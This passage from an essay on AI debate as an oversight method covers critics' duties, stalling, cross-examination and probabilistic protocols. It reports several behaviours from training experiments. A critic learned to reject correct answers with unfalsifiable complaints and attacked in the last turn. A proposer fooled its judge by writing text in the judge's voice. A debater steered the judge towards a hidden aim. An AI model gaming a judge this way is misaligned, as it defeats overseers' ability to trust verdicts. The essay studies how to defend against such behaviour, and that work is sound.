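Their main example is a murder trial. The prosecution has established that the defendant killed the victim with malice. The defence claims self-defence and calls a witness who says that the victim attacked with a knife. This testimony meets the burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence to put the matter in dispute. The prosecution's witness then says that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, self-defence succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to persuade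 the jury that the killing wasn't self-defence. It would fail in a civil court, where the defendant has to persuade the jury that it was.

The same evidence can therefore meet one standard of proof and fail another, so raising the standard is a powerful move. It can be a fair one, as when a court requires little proof at the start of a trial and much more at the end. Gordon and colleagues likewise let the rules of a dialogue change the standard from stage to stage. The change is unfair when one party makes it alone, after seeing which standard the other has met.

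### What a critic owes

Van Laar and Krabbe think theorists have paid too much attention to the duties of people who make claims and too little to those of their critics. They use "burden of criticism" to mean the duties people take on when they criticise, not a duty to criticise. The main one is to respond when the other side asks about the criticism.

They distinguish criticisms by how much guidance each gives. "Why is there no living organism in the tube?" gives almost none, so they call it a pure challenge. "Are you sure? Could arsenic be doing the work of phosphorus?" is a bound challenge, because it tells Bruce what he has to rule out. Wilma doesn't have to believe that arsenic can do this, only hold that Bruce hasn't ruled it out.

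What the critic must then do depends on whether the challenged statement is a presumption, which is something the parties agreed to take for granted or that people accept by entering a certain kind of discussion. Biologists, for example, normally presume that life needs phosphorus. A party can withdraw a presumption only by explaining why. Some starting points are fixed for the whole discussion, and nobody may withdraw them. Leaving those aside, the rules are roughly as follows.

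| The proposer asks | When this is allowed | When the critic must answer |
|---|---|---|
| What makes you doubt this? | Always | If the critic challenged a presumption |
| Why is the opposite true? | If the critic denied the claim outright | Whenever it is allowed |
| What entitles you to challenge this? | If the critic challenged a presumption | Whenever it is allowed |

A critic need not explain its doubt about something that isn't a presumption. Van Laar and Krabbe still think explaining is better because it helps resolve the disagreement. In *Criticism in Need of Clarification*, Van Laar (2014) likewise finds that even a critic that doubts without taking an opposing position has some burden of criticism.

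Suppose engineers normally presume that nobody has tampered with their logs. The staller would then have to explain why it suspects that somebody deleted entries. This is less demanding than the Carneades treatment of exceptions, since a possible explanation is much easier to supply than evidence. The staller could write that a careless administrator might have cleaned up the files. But unlike a bare "why?", this would at least give the proposer something specific to answer and let the judge consider whether the explanation was likely.

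### A critic who can't name the flaw

This may silence a critic who senses that something is wrong but can't yet say what. An experienced mathematician may distrust a proof long before finding the error. In AI debate, an argument may also be obfuscated, so that neither side can find the flaw with reasonable effort.

Van Laar and Krabbe's rules, as stated, mostly avoid this problem. The critic may doubt any ordinary claim without explaining why, and when it does have to give reasons, it only has to give those it is aware of. The rules are a problem for it only if it challenges a presumption or says outright that the answer is wrong. The second restriction seems fair, because a critic with only a hunch shouldn't say the answer is wrong.

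How much weight the judge should give an unexplained doubt still depends on how often the critic doubts correct answers. If the critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. If it objects to everything, its objections carry no information. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained rarely conceded by the end, so the judge would have learned very little from its unexplained doubts. An AI critic has to give reasons mainly because training has made its unexplained doubts of little use as evidence, even when some of them are right.

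One compromise is for a critic that finds no error to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needs checking. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to do this instead of calling the solution correct, since it might have missed something.

One of their transcripts contains a criticism of this kind. The task is to find a number based on *x* + *y*, given that *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. The proposer answers correctly. The critic asks the judge to examine a derivative "carefully" but doesn't allege a mistake. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard, and the judge accepts the solution.

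Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff, but an honest critic following the instruction could have written the same thing. The criticism is weak because it points to the derivative, which hardly matters. The proposer used the derivative to discuss whether *x* and *y* could differ, then found both by simple algebra that doesn't depend on it. To be useful, a critic who points to a step would have to say what in the answer would change if that step were wrong. Critics can often do that without having found an error, so it seems a reasonable minimum to ask.

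### "Not a complete proof"

In July 2026, four researchers published a training experiment that shows what can happen when a critic has no such duty. They used harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics questions. A 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 played both proposer and critic. The weak judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In separate runs, the same Qwen3 model served as a strong judge.

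In the shorter version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge decided. In the longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic then had the last word. The team also trained a proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and one rewarded directly for correct answers, which they expected to do best.

With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy in both versions of debate rose to between those two. With the strong judge, accuracy also rose, but it barely differed between methods. However, in the longer debates with the weak judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the strong judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

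The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn solutions whether or not they were right, with phrases such as "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the longer version it often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

These complaints are a clear case of raising the standard. MATH problems ask for an answer, and a solution can reach the right one without being a complete proof. The complaints are therefore often true, which makes them hard to refute, but they don't show that the answer is wrong. The critic also reads the solution before complaining, so it can always demand more detail than the solution gives.

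Some complaints of this sort are legitimate, because wrong answers often depend on a skipped step, and a good critic should ask about that step. The burden of criticism helps separate these complaints from the rest. "You divided by *x* without showing that it isn't zero" identifies the gap and suggests what might go wrong there, while "This is insufficient as a proof" does neither and would fit nearly any solution.

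Sometimes the task itself requires proof that the answer is complete. In another transcript that Kenton and colleagues reproduce, the task is to find all values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The proposer finds 64 and ¼, and the critic objects that it hasn't proved these are the only ones. The word "all" makes this a legitimate demand, but the proposer had already met it by reducing the problem to a quadratic equation with exactly two roots and checking the one special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. The critic had denied that the proposer met the existing standard, rather than raising that standard, and a capable judge can check whether the proposer met it.

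Developers can make such complaints less effective by fixing the standard in advance. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge that the proposer wins if its final answer is correct. The proposer may use standard undergraduate mathematics without proof, but must fully prove any advanced result it relies on. This leaves much less room for a critic to demand a "complete proof", although a critic could still try to influence the judge's decision about what counts as advanced.

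A lower standard also makes the judge's work harder. If the proposer had to give valid reasoning, the judge could reject a solution after finding one bad step. When only the final answer counts, a judge who finds a bad step still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge may then have to solve the problem independently, which removes part of the advantage debate was supposed to bring.

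### Why accuracy rose anyway

The proposer in the July experiment kept improving even though the judge rejected more of its correct answers. The team suggested this was because the proposer still had an incentive to give the best solution it could, even if it would probably lose.

The training method makes this plausible. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If harsh criticism lowers every attempt's reward by the same amount, the reduction cancels out and right answers keep their advantage, as with the lying critic discussed earlier.

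Unfair criticism can be harmless for a while and then stop the learning almost completely, because when the judge rejects all eight attempts, there is no difference between them to learn from. Suppose that four attempts are right and four are wrong, and that each verdict is a simple win or loss. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects all eight about a third of the time. If it accepts only 2% and 0.5%, it rejects all eight about nine times in ten.

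The experiment is also fairly thin evidence, because the results come from a single random seed and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the runs without a critic. They described the results as signs of life and thought the critic's behaviour might be the most important finding.

### The Google DeepMind study

Kenton and colleagues published a similar but larger experiment in August 2026, with more encouraging results. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no further training and could solve about 67% of the test problems alone.

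Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge by writing remarks in the voice of an approving judge or a defeated opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its rewards rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

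| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or about 45% of the gap. The absolute gain is small, and it is less certain than the statistics imply, because they were calculated as if several attempts at one problem were independent. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more. When nobody has an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

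Success depended on limiting the critic's visible text to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. Its private reasoning could be any length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic dominated because its critiques grew longer and the judge was biased towards long answers. A word limit is a crude way to enforce the burden of criticism. A critic can write "this isn't rigorous" in a few words, while a subtle error may take a page to explain, so a limit hinders the honest critic more than the dishonest one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may block substantive criticisms and let subtle flaws through.

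Still, a critic can meet the burden of proof in a hundred words. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression by assuming that a certain sum reached its lowest conceivable value. The critic flatly called the answer incorrect, and so had to show why. It pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value, because the equation they would have to solve has only one real root. The judge checked this and ruled for the critic.

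Several differences could explain why the July critics did more damage. They could write up to 768 tokens per turn, roughly 550 words, and the weak judge was a much less capable model. Kenton and colleagues also note that the July team's debaters had nearly mastered the MATH problems before training, which they think led the team to restrict the models' reasoning. The critic's last word, which the July team partly blamed, can't fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind runs.

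The judge's ability probably matters a great deal. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, the critic started bluffing and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply helped considerably with the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. A right of reply seems most valuable when the judge can't tell whether a complaint is fair.

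It might be simpler not to train the critic at all, since an untrained critic gets no reward for raising the standard. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the proposer's accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than none. Their result deserves somewhat more weight because they used real training, in which models can learn tricks that can't be found by selecting from existing outputs. But neither test was large enough to settle the question.

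### Penalising spurious critiques

The July team proposed, but hadn't tested, giving the critic a large penalty if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, meaning that the critic made it to win whether or not the answer was right. The idea is attractive because bluffing currently carries no penalty for the critic.

Its effects depend on how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that a successful critique earns the critic 1, silence earns 0, and a critique that the judge considers spurious costs *P*. Let *m* be the chance that an invented objection succeeds, and *e* the chance that the judge dismisses a real flaw as spurious. Bluffing doesn't pay if

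*P* > *m* / (1 − *m*),

and a critic who is certain of a real flaw still gains by speaking if

*P* < (1 − *e*) / *e*.

Both can be true only if *m* + *e* is less than 1. The range of workable penalties narrows as invented objections succeed more often. If they succeed 60% of the time and the judge dismisses 20% of real flaws, the penalty has to be between 1.5 and 4. If they succeed 90% of the time, as they might with a judge that rejects most correct answers, the penalty must exceed 9, and even a critic who is certain of a flaw will stay silent unless the judge dismisses fewer than 10% of real flaws.

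Critics who are unsure are even more sensitive to the size of the penalty. In the 60% and 20% example, speaking is worthwhile with a penalty of 2 if the critic is at least one-third sure that the flaw is real, but with a penalty of 3 it has to be at least three-quarters sure. Developers would usually want to hear from a critic that was 60% sure of an error in an important answer, but a slightly excessive penalty would keep it quiet.

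There are reasons to expect judges to dismiss a fair number of real flaws. The proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, including the correct ones. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, using an answer key the critic couldn't see. The critic learned only slowly, possibly because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was its only task.

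A critic who is honestly searching for a flaw can also look like one who is bluffing. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, and its critics often announced a flaw, realised that it wasn't one, and tried another before finding a real error. By then, the judge was likely to distrust them. Penalising each false alarm would punish them again for thinking aloud. Letting critics reason privately would solve much of this problem. The penalty could also exempt any objection that the critic withdraws before the proposer has to answer it.

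A penalty for false statements would also miss the July critics' usual complaint, "this is not a complete proof", because it is often true. The penalty would work better against invented quotations, because a program can check them against the proposer's text without relying on the judge. For complaints about completeness, it makes more sense to set the standard before the debate and require the critic to name the missing step.

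The size of the penalty could also depend on what the critic claims. A critic who says that the answer is wrong would risk the full penalty, while one who says "I'm not sure that this step covers negative numbers" would risk little and gain less if the doubt proved justified. This follows van Laar and Krabbe's distinction between denying a claim and doubting it, and it would give an uncertain critic something honest to say. But it works only if the judge gives less weight to a doubt than to a denial, because otherwise critics will learn to phrase every bluff as a doubt.

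## What questions cost, and how debate protocols limit them

A penalty for spurious critiques works only if somebody can recognise them. Designers of debate protocols have mostly tried to avoid that problem by choosing rules under which stalling brings no advantage, so that nobody needs to know why a debater asked a question.

Stalling usually works because answering a question takes much more effort than asking it. The later rules that Barnes and colleagues tried reduce this advantage by narrowing the debate. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and list their objections to the other side's claims. One disputed objection then becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate mainly on the final round.

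In the patch debate, the staller won because the proposer ran out of space before it could explain the lock. Under these rules, a debate that had moved on to whether somebody deleted log entries would be decided on that point alone, and the proposer would need only one good answer about it.

However, each argument is limited to 250 characters, so even an honest debater will be vague. A dishonest one can later claim to have meant whatever helps defend the point under attack. Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop this.

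### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, the questioner picks something the opponent wrote and asks an earlier copy of the opponent about it. The copy dates from just after the opponent wrote that text, so it has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack. The question and the answer can each be at most 200 characters long, and the questioner can quote the exchange to the judge.

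All of this happens outside the main debate, so answering doesn't use up the answerer's space or the judge's attention. If the questioner wants the judge to see the exchange, it has to give up space for one of its own arguments, so a pointless question wastes the questioner's space rather than the answerer's.

Cross-examination would also have helped the honest side in the exchange about ice of varying density. A copy would gain nothing by replying with its own questions, because the main debate would continue without it and the honest debater could ask again.

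### The iceberg's displacement

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

The water level stays the same, since the air weighs almost nothing. More of the ice is under water once it has sunk, but the bubble no longer displaces any water.

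The argument uses "the iceberg's displacement" in two senses. The volume of ice below the waterline does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the combined volume of ice and air increased, but it doesn't. The honest debater could explain this to the judge directly, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent whether the phrase refers to ice and air or only to ice, then chooses its next move based on the answer.

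- **Only ice.** The honest debater quotes this and attacks the last step of the argument. More ice under water doesn't mean that the iceberg displaces more water in total.
- **Ice and air.** The honest debater quotes this and attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The air doesn't sink lower in the water, because it escapes.
- **A refusal, or "neither".** The honest debater rewords the question to meet the complaint. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater shows the judge the refusals as evidence of evasion.

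Switching between the two answers doesn't help the copy either, because the honest debater can quote the contradiction. The method works because the copy has to choose a meaning before it knows which step the honest debater will attack.

Refusals are the hardest case for the judge because an honest expert might also say "neither". Barnes and colleagues point out that even "weight" has two reasonable meanings here, which differ slightly because air buoys the iceberg up. A judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether the copy is being careful or evasive.

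A partial solution is to stop a debater from relying on a claim it earlier refused to commit to, whatever its reason for refusing. Its opponent can enforce this by quoting the refusal. An honest debater that refused a badly worded question loses little, because it can still rely on a more precise claim.

### Backtracking, gambles and obscure questions

The backtracking rule for human debaters lets a surprised questioner send the debate back to an earlier round. The rule depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose can keep the debate from ever ending by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. Barnes and colleagues accepted this because AI debaters wouldn't need the rule.

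They also suggested, but hadn't tested, a version with two players on each side. One player from each team leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed an answer to suit the moment, the opponent's absent teammate reads the debate up to the disputed answer and answers the same question. The challenger's teammate then sees both answers and guesses which one came from the absent player. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the whole debate.

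Readers who commented on this proposal pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of winning should make a challenge even if it suspects nothing. One reader suggested that the challenger instead ask a yes-or-no question and win if the two teammates disagree. But the challenger could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates might well disagree, like whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there.

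Obscure questions are a problem for AI debaters too, because the questioner can choose which answer to show. If an honest model misreads an obscure question one time in ten, asking it ten times gives the questioner about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to quote. Telling the judge how often each answer came up would make this trick much less effective, though the judge would have a little more to read.

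Losing debaters also have reason to gamble on ordinary objections. Barnes and colleagues note that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. It will keep gambling unless each attempt carries a penalty.

### Paying for another round

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a related problem they call looping. If a random draw decides which debater chooses the next subject, the dishonest debater can ask the same question every time it gets the choice, and the debate may never reach a point the judge can understand.

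Their solution is to ask both debaters, at the end of each round, whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next subject. If both are, a random draw decides between them.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the endless "why". Suppose that a critic gains 1 point for winning and loses 0.02 points for each challenge, and that every reason has two premises, as in the earlier example. A critic who knows that the flaw is ten levels down needs 11 challenges. It loses 0.22 points, which leaves it with 0.78 if it wins. A critic who challenges everything down to that level needs 2,047 challenges and loses about 41 points, even though winning earns only 1.

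The penalty per question has the advantage of being the same whatever the critic's motive, and unlike a cap on the critic's text, it lets the critic decide which points are worth pursuing. But it deters only stallers who expect to gain less than they lose in penalties. The staller in the patch debate asked four questions along a single branch. At 0.02 each, the penalties total 0.08, so stalling is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than eight percentage points.

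A much higher penalty for each challenge would stop this staller, but it would also deter some honest critics. If the penalty were 0.2, a critic who saw a one-in-ten chance of exposing a serious error would do better to keep quiet.

### Obfuscated arguments

An honest critic can accept the penalty for using rounds if it knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep the critic from locating the flaw by making an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find even if both know the conclusion is false.

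In formal logic, a dishonest debater can defend a false conclusion F by picking a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each of them again in the same way. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 statements, and exactly one is false. An honest critic who picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

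Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but neither side knows enough about the factors to say which.

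The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof, saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and a critic who insists that something is wrong but can't say what. Every step the judge might check in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Obfuscated arguments make it very hard to tell good-faith from bad-faith questioning. An honest critic can do little against one except ask the other side to prove one step after another, and a critic who wants to stall a sound argument does the same.

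In the RSA example, the honest debater might be able to explain why its own proof is easier to check. In the physics debates, the honest side had no such explanation. When Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

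Obfuscated arguments tend to be long, with many steps that all have to be true, but honest arguments can look like this too. Two honest arguments about physics puzzles each had around 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out. An expert may sense from years of solving problems that an approach is needlessly messy, but this is hard to justify to a judge without that experience.

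The problem also weakens the theoretical case for debate. With cross-examination, debate can in principle settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Barnes and Christiano explain that this result assumes debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in a bad argument. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

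### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. (They first published it in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.) The proposer becomes a "prover" and the critic an "estimator", whose only task is to say how likely things are. After the prover has given its answer and the estimator has said how likely it is to be right, each round goes roughly as follows:

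1. The prover breaks the current claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round.

In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it has correctly named the direction of the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol measures the error by comparing the estimator's new probabilities with its previous ones. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

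Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Hiding the flaw from everyone worked well before, but now it means the prover can't identify a sub-claim whose estimate is far off.

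The protocol also handles a critic who doubts everything. The estimator has to put a number on each doubt instead of just writing "this isn't a complete proof", and the prover can pick the number that is furthest from the truth. The stakes rise from round to round, so an estimator that lies early and switches to honest answers later loses more than it gained.

Small doubts about many sub-claims are harder to punish. Suppose a correct argument has 100 sub-claims that must all be true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. If it treats them as independent, it gives the conclusion only about a 37% chance, yet the prover can point only to an error of one percentage point on each sub-claim.

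Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 100, which is far too high to be useful. An honest prover can win if it can find a stable argument whose sub-claims it can answer correctly. An honest estimator can win on average against a false answer, even if the argument is unstable, using not much more computation than the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

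They also draw some practical advice from the theory. Debaters should have unequal roles, with one proposing and defending an answer while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. Debaters should state their uncertainty, for instance by reporting how likely each step is to be true. In training, the critic should get several updates for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always faces a critic that has adapted to its current methods.

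Stating a probability would let an uncertain critic do more than attack or concede, but only if training rewards accurate numbers.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator, and neither model learned its role. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both models started as the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and were then trained separately. A stronger commercial model judged the final sub-claims by majority vote over several attempts.

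The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). A score of 0 is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Following the theory, Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every training step and the prover at every fifth.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In one transcript from a three-billion-parameter version, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, although it was given the whole passage.

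Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from gradual updates. Even if honest play is the best strategy, training may never reach it. The parts of their system also made each other worse. Incoherent sub-claims made the judge's verdicts unreliable, so the estimator had little to learn from, and a poor estimator gave the prover no clear errors to exploit.

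This account is plausible, but the experiment can't support their stronger claim that the failure wasn't merely due to scale. They trained their largest model, which had eight billion parameters, for only 120 steps. They also kept the debates shallow to save computing power and didn't measure obfuscation. They say the results don't refute the protocol. The experiment does suggest that a model must be able to break a claim into relevant parts before anyone can train it to do so honestly. Kenton and colleagues trained much more capable models, and we would learn a good deal more from a similar test with models of that kind.

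### How many checks an argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice defends an answer and Bob checks it. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone agrees beforehand on the rule that connects the sub-claims to the conclusion, such as "the claim is true if most of these papers support it".

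Bob can then show that Alice's conclusion depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random for Alice to defend next. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge checks the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers support her claim. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she lied about at least one sixth of all the papers. These lies are all among the two thirds she said were supportive. If Bob picks one of those papers at random, his chance of catching a lie is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. After ten independent picks, his chance of having caught a lie is at least 94%.

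Now suppose Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her claim. A single false entry would overturn the majority, so if Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie. To be certain, he would have to check all 50.

The fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, distinguishes these cases. It is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. Each sub-claim *i* has a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, and any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

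Bob picks each sub-claim with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so the sub-claims she got wrong have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones they are.

When every supporting item counts equally, ρ = *s*/*k*, where *s* is the number of items that Alice says support her conclusion and *k* is the minimum number of them that she says would have to be false to overturn it. For a majority vote among 99 papers, this gives the following figures.

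| Papers said to support the claim | False entries needed to overturn it | ρ | Lowest chance that one check catches a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

These chances multiply across the rounds of a debate. If ρ is the limit in each round and there are *d* rounds, Bob follows a lie down to the judge with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Catching a liar reliably therefore takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, ρ^*d* is 1,024, and about 3,000 debates would catch a liar roughly 95% of the time. If each step had 99 sub-claims, checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

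No protocol can do much better without further assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a matching lower bound for any procedure that uses human judgement as a black box, seeing the judge's answers but not how the judge reaches them. If the best available argument has *d* rounds and a sensitivity of ρ at every step, finding a flaw requires on the order of ρ^*d* questions to the judge. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 819 questions. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest helper.

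The protocol leaves very little room for bad-faith questioning. An honest Bob follows a formula instead of choosing what to ask. A dishonest Bob can pick any sub-claim, but an honest Alice with a stable argument can answer correctly on all of them and still wins. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. By contrast, the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's.

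The theory treats the judge's answer to each final question as the truth, but in practice the judge can be wrong. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 30 of those 3,000 debates by accident, while the protocol might catch a liar only three times. A loss would therefore be weak evidence of lying unless the judge's errors were much rarer than the lies Bob expected to find.

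### When "prove every item" is a fair demand

These results suggest that a critic's demand for proof of every item is unreasonable if ρ is much smaller than the number of items, though this is an inference from the theorem and not part of it. For example, a critic who insists on going through all 66 supporting papers is asking for far more than the judge needs, and the proposer can fairly ask the critic to pick ten at random instead.

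If ρ is close to the number of items, the critic has a valid concern, because a single false item would overturn the conclusion and a small sample would probably miss it. The right next step depends on how precisely the judge can check each item.

A mathematical proof in 40 steps has a ρ of 40 if every step is necessary, but that isn't a fault. Each step is either valid or not, so the proposer should write them all out for a person or program to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate only the rest.

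When the items depend on judgement, the flaw is in the argument itself. Suppose the judge checks all 50 papers in the closest case and assesses each correctly 98% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake is about 64%, and one mistake could reverse the result. Even proving every item wouldn't settle the matter, so Alice shouldn't rest her conclusion on such a narrow majority.

By this standard, it was fair for the staller in the patch debate to ask whether anyone had deleted log entries. The proposer's argument depended on five basic facts, one of which was that nobody had deleted any, and the conclusion no longer followed if any of the five was false. The proposer's best response would have been to stop defending the logs and add independent evidence, such as the results of a test in which the software saved thousands of orders at once.

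Suppose the proposer offered three separate lines of evidence and everyone agreed that any two would be enough. Then ρ would be 1.5, and doubts about only the logs couldn't overturn the conclusion. A staller might still dispute whether two are enough, so the protocol requires agreement on the rule before the debate starts. Outside mathematics and simple examples about counting papers, getting that agreement may be the hardest part.

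### Hidden aims within the rules

Even a protocol that makes stalling pointless doesn't control everything a debater does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) describes protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues studied one of these protocols, which includes a form of cross-examination. They found that a debater can use its choice of winning arguments to pursue a hidden aim and still pass the protocol's accuracy checks.

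Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right and can prove it in several ways. If the debater also wants to imply that somebody neglected the bridge's maintenance, it can choose the evidence that suggests this. Each piece of evidence may be accurate and relevant, and a cross-examiner will find nothing to contradict. The judge reaches the correct verdict on the bridge but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody has argued for openly or had a chance to dispute.

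Questions offer the same freedom. A critic in this debate might ask when anyone last inspected the bolts. The question bears on safety, so a relevance rule would allow it, but it also hints at negligence. One such question means very little, but twenty with the same slant may leave a strong impression.

Holland and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of pattern. In their version of the protocol, the cross-examiner can object to a consistent lean over many rounds even if no single statement is inaccurate enough to challenge. This catches the strategy they studied and still leaves an honest debater with a good chance of winning, but it gives the judge more work. They don't claim it would stop other ways of passing on hidden information.

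Their check compares numerical estimates with the true probabilities, so bias has a clear meaning. It is much less clear how to measure bias in ordinary questions, because nobody knows what an unbiased selection would look like. Random selection, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, would take the choice away from the critic, but the prover would still decide which sub-claims to list. In the bridge debate, the prover could fill the list with maintenance records.

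## How courts, public bodies and debate contests limit questioning

A trial judge would find the twenty slanted questions about the bridge familiar. Courts, public bodies and debate contests all have to decide when a run of questions has gone too far, and they do it without proof that honest questioning wins. Their rules are worth studying because people have spent decades trying to get around them.

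### A judge's control over questions in court

In US federal trials, Federal Rule of Evidence 611 gives the judge reasonable control over how lawyers examine witnesses, to help find the truth, save time and protect witnesses from "harassment or undue embarrassment" (Indiana University, *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence*). Under the rule, cross-examination should stay within the subjects the witness has already testified about and matters that affect the witness's credibility.

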